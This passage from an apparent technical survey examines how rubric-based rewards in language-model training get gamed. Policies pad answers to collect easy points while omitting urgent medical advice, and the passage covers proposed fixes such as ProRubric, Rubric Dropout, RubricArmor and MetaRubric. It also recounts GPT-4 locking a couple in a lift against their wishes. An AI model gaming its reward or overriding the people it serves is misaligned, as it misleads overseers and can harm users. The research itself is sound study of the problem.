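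That study attributes the damage to adding up points across criteria, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. Its evidence comes from small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were grouped, and a group earned points only if an answer met all of its criteria, appropriateness fell by about a third less during training, so addition explains only part of the damage.

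Length does not fully explain the problem either. In the same study, a policy trained to write 42% less scored only slightly higher for appropriateness, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. Some tests now penalize long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. This reduces the benefit of padding, but a short answer can leave out crucial advice.

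### Knowing when to stop training

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The program then measures how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

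gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Each log probability is an average per token (a word or piece of a word), so long answers don't dominate. The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.3 means that removing the rubric cuts the probability of a typical token to about 74% of what it was. As the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

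The method works because models follow a rubric well when they can read it. The panel gave the untrained policy's medical answers 0.75 when the policy saw the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Scores with the rubric in view stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak verifier, so the target did not fall as the policy got worse. Longer answers alone did not close the gap between scores with and without the rubric. Answers grew most under the weak verifier, where the gap stopped narrowing or widened again.

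In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap was closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, but someone watching only GPT-4o-mini's own score would have had no reason to stop before the end. In medicine, across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping at the verifier's highest score lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

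Rezaei and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method. Without a verifier, the policy learns to imitate the answers it would have written if it had seen the rubric. Rubric scores rose about as much as they did with a verifier. In medicine, the average gain was 6.1 points without a verifier and 5.9 with one.

Both the signal and the training method treat an answer that follows the rubric as the ideal, so neither can detect what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training the medical policy, even though judges without the rubric ranked it below the original on 78.4% of questions.

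## Rewriting ambiguous rules and rubrics

Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and noise correction leave a rule's wording unchanged, but a developer can also reword the rule or tell the judge how to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods for both from American law, where courts and agencies have long had to apply vague statutes consistently.

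### From a principle to a training label

Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic that replaces many human judgements with a list of written principles. In its first stage, a language model answers a request that may be harmful, a copy of the model criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises it. The revised answers become training examples. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better follows a randomly chosen principle. Reinforcement learning then uses these picks as it would use human comparisons.

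A principle can be ambiguous as written. One of Anthropic's early principles favoured the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", which leaves open whether a chatbot may harm one user for the sake of everyone else. Ambiguity can also arise when a model applies a principle. A model told to minimise harm may count only physical injury in one conversation and include damage to reputation in the next. Courts can consult records of what legislators intended, but Constitutional AI has no such record for its principles.

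He and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During an epidemic lockdown, a couple who seemed unaware of the danger asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

### Measuring disagreement between judges

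To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues ask several judges whether an answer complies with a rule, and compute the entropy of their verdicts:

disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges who answer yes. The result is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

A panel of five open-weight language models from Alibaba, Meta and Google judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. An answer that gives a recipe, for example, expresses no desire, so a judge has to decide whether that breaks the rule.

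One remedy is to give every judge the same method of interpretation. He et al. wrote 12 such methods. A narrow one keeps to the literal text, a broad one considers the rule's purpose, and the other ten adapt more specific principles that courts use. They tested the methods on the five rules that had divided the panel most. On each rule, judges with no method disagreed the most or nearly the most. Many of the methods reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

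He et al. argue that allowing fewer methods can't increase disagreement, except when judges fail to follow them. That is true if only one method remains, but not in general. If eleven methods lead to "yes" and one to "no", the disagreement is 0.41. Keeping only the "no" method and one "yes" method raises it to 1.

### Rewording the rules

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each answer 12 times, once under each method of interpretation. A smaller model saw a few conversations that had split these verdicts and proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording with the least disagreement and repeated the process until the gains became negligible. In a second version, the rewriting model learned by reinforcement learning from

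reward = (1 − β) × (1 − disagreement) + β × (1 − edit distance)

where the edit distance measures how much of the text has changed and β sets how much that matters. The table shows shortened versions of the five rules they rewrote, with the average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
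| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

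Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for these five rules. But the first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. A recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so the new rule settles whether a response that doesn't mention torture complies. The new rule might also let a chatbot stay neutral when a user defends torture, which the old rule did not allow.

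Low disagreement between judges is not enough. If every answer passes a rule, disagreement is zero, but the rule provides no training signal. Judges can also agree on the wrong reading, as they would if a company replaced "well supported" with "has references". He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

Their data also show that agreement within one model doesn't guarantee agreement between models. In over 85% of conversations, the five judges disagreed about a rule on equality and discrimination. Yet changing the method of interpretation hardly affected Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on that rule (a disagreement of at most 0.029). The rewritten rules were tuned to that one model, so a panel of different models may still disagree about them.

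He and colleagues trained only the model that rewrites rules. They did not train a chatbot on labels from the clearer rules, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

### Four repairs for rubrics

Four studies from 2026 trained policies with repaired rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which changes how points add up. Rubric Dropout, from Yang and colleagues, hides some of the criteria at each training step. RubricArmor, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for loopholes before training begins. MetaRubric, from Fan and Yoon, revises the criteria during training.

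| Method | Main fault addressed | Extra cost | Judge in training | Judge in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Bad aggregation: easy points make up for a critical omission | One rewrite of each rubric before training | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Rubric Dropout | Lenient judge: the same false credit pays at every step | No extra judging | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RubricArmor | Missing or unclear criteria | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per question | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
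| MetaRubric | Unclear criteria and a lenient judge | Extra scoring and review throughout training | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |

In ProRubric and Rubric Dropout, the two judges come from different companies. In RubricArmor and MetaRubric, both come from OpenAI, so a policy might raise its test score by exploiting a bias the judges share.

### Criteria that must hold together

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever. A fever at that age needs medical attention the same day. In this invented rubric, the first three criteria are about getting help and the last three are about care at home.

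| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen today | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives 38°C as the threshold for a fever | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests extra feeds | 1 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Ordinary weighted sum** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |
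| **Points only for complete groups** | | **0.6** | **0.4** |

Under the ordinary sum, the padded answer wins even though it omits the most important advice, because its tips about home care make up for the lost points. ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The padded answer then loses all six points in the group about getting help. Adding the missing advice would raise its reward by 0.6, compared with 0.3 under the ordinary sum.

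Points still add up across groups, so if home care were worth six points and getting help four, the padded answer would win 0.6 to 0.4.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a paragraph, and the training judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that forfeits the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses supply some of the penalties that ordinary rubrics tend to lack. When researchers edited answers to recommend a needless high-risk test, the ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points out of 100, while ProRubric's fell by 5.8.

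The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Appropriateness is again the score on the physicians' criteria, and coverage is the score on ordinary rubric criteria.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
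| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In medicine, having a judge read the unchanged checklist and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the main benefit came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

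The damage was smaller with ProRubric but still large. Policies trained with it wrote about 9,800 characters per medical answer, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. When judges compared the two models' answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of decided cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 33%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the groups, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

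A policy trained to imitate high-scoring answers did better than any of these, with an appropriateness of 66.3. Each training example was the best of six attempts by rubric score, and selecting answers this way is a much weaker form of optimisation than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. However, the policy lost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

### Hiding part of the rubric

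Rubric Dropout leaves the wording of every criterion unchanged. At each training step, it randomly removes some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three, and computes the reward from those that remain. Training compares 16 answers to each question with one another, so it scores all 16 with the same reduced rubric.

Suppose an answer leads its rivals by 4 points, and each criterion has an independent one-half chance of being hidden at each step. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it disappears on half of the steps. If it comes from four one-point criteria, it disappears only one time in 16. The lead shrinks by half on average in both cases, but it varies much more when it depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of tricks that fool the judge on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

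Hiding criteria also makes the reward for important ones unsteady. If half the rubric is hidden at each training step, the advice to have the baby seen today would earn nothing on half of the steps. Hiding criteria doesn't add any that are missing from the rubric, either.

The scores below come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded Qwen3-8B on questions and rubrics not used in training. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

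| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores barely changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. Most of the benefit was that scores fell more slowly after their peak, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less. The training judge also remained lenient. With half of the criteria hidden, it gave credit that Sonnet did not on 37% of medical criteria, compared with 40% in ordinary training. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score late in training to 27.7, below the score with the full rubric.

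Rubrics often include near-duplicate criteria. In one rubric for a question about rolling a die, three criteria check much the same calculation. If two criteria reward the same thing and ordinary dropout hides each half of the time, at least one of them remains on 75% of steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in each of six comparisons across subjects and model sizes.

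These gains are less certain than they look, because most settings had only one training run. Only medicine with a 4-billion-parameter policy had two runs of each kind of dropout. Yang and colleagues compare the later pair, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout scored 23.1. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout scored 26.2. The two runs of ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points, and the worse one was no better than training on the full rubric, which scored 23.2. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

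### Attacking a rubric before training

In one example from *Rubric Armor*, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. RubricArmor tries to find such answers before a policy does:

1. An "attacker" model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
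2. The verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The program accepts the new rubric only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. It stopped early for more than half of the questions.

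An attacker of this kind could plausibly have found the keyword list about wine stains. It would help less with the choice between the single sentence and the full guide, because the quality judge would first need an interpretation of "short and complete". By default, one language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played every role except the verifier, so a misunderstanding could pass all the checks.

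Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics that the model wrote in one attempt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. In one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

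They then trained three policies on 2,000 questions from real chatbot users. The table shows scores on the hard part of HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Policy | Untrained | Rubrics written in one attempt | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor also had the best length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general instruction following. The smallest policy's win rate against a reference model was 24.3% with RubricArmor and 18.2% with rubrics written in one attempt. For Qwen3-4B, the win rates were 42.4% and 41.7%.

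Longer answers alone therefore don't explain the improvement. But the scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether the reward kept rising after quality began to fall. The policies may have exploited the rubric less, or they may have learned more from better criteria. Yang and colleagues call their evidence about reward hacking indirect.

### Revising criteria while the policy trains

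MetaRubric identifies unclear criteria only after the policy's behavior exposes them. For the patient with a stent, changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" would make a judge less likely to credit a general remark about regions.

Between stages of training, a language model reads some of the policy's answers and proposes a new wording for one criterion. The program tests the proposal on 20 cases that the proposer has not seen. It accepts the new wording only if agreement with a set of reference judgements rises by more than two percentage points and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged. Fan and Yoon use the original rubric as the standard for that review, to keep criteria from drifting towards whatever the policy already does. However, GPT-5.4-mini proposes the wording, supplies the reference judgements and carries out the review, so the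 checks are not independent.

The program also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails:

new weight = original weight × e^τ

After each stage, τ rises by 0.1 × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate). If the policy fails 70% of the criteria in one group and 40% on average, τ rises by 0.03 and the weight by about 3%. No weight can rise more than 20% above its original value, and an optional criterion can't come to outweigh an essential one.

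To deal with a lenient judge, MetaRubric uses three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer fulfils it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's credit is the lowest of the three. An answer that discusses regions without asking where the patient lives might get 0.8 for fulfilment, but it should get 0 for content and so no credit. The same judge gives all three scores, so this works only if asking directly about content makes the judge stricter.

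PubMedQA is the most independent test, because its medical questions have known answers (yes, no or maybe). The middle columns of the table show ordinary training with a fixed rubric and the best of three alternative training algorithms.

| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary training | Best alternative algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
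| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Fan and Yoon emphasise gains of 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary training. The gains over the best alternative algorithm are only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 on the accuracy criteria in the hard part of HealthBench before training, 10.6 after ordinary training and 13.0 with MetaRubric. One alternative algorithm reached 13.3. Keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered MetaRubric's score by 3.2 points, and removing the checks for content and evidence lowered it by 1.2.

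The new wording did not help much by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh policy on the final rubric without further revisions, it scored 9.0, less than ordinary training had achieved with the original rubric. They suggest that the benefit comes from changing the rubric as the policy's mistakes change. If so, a developer could not repair a rubric once this way and reuse it for the next model.
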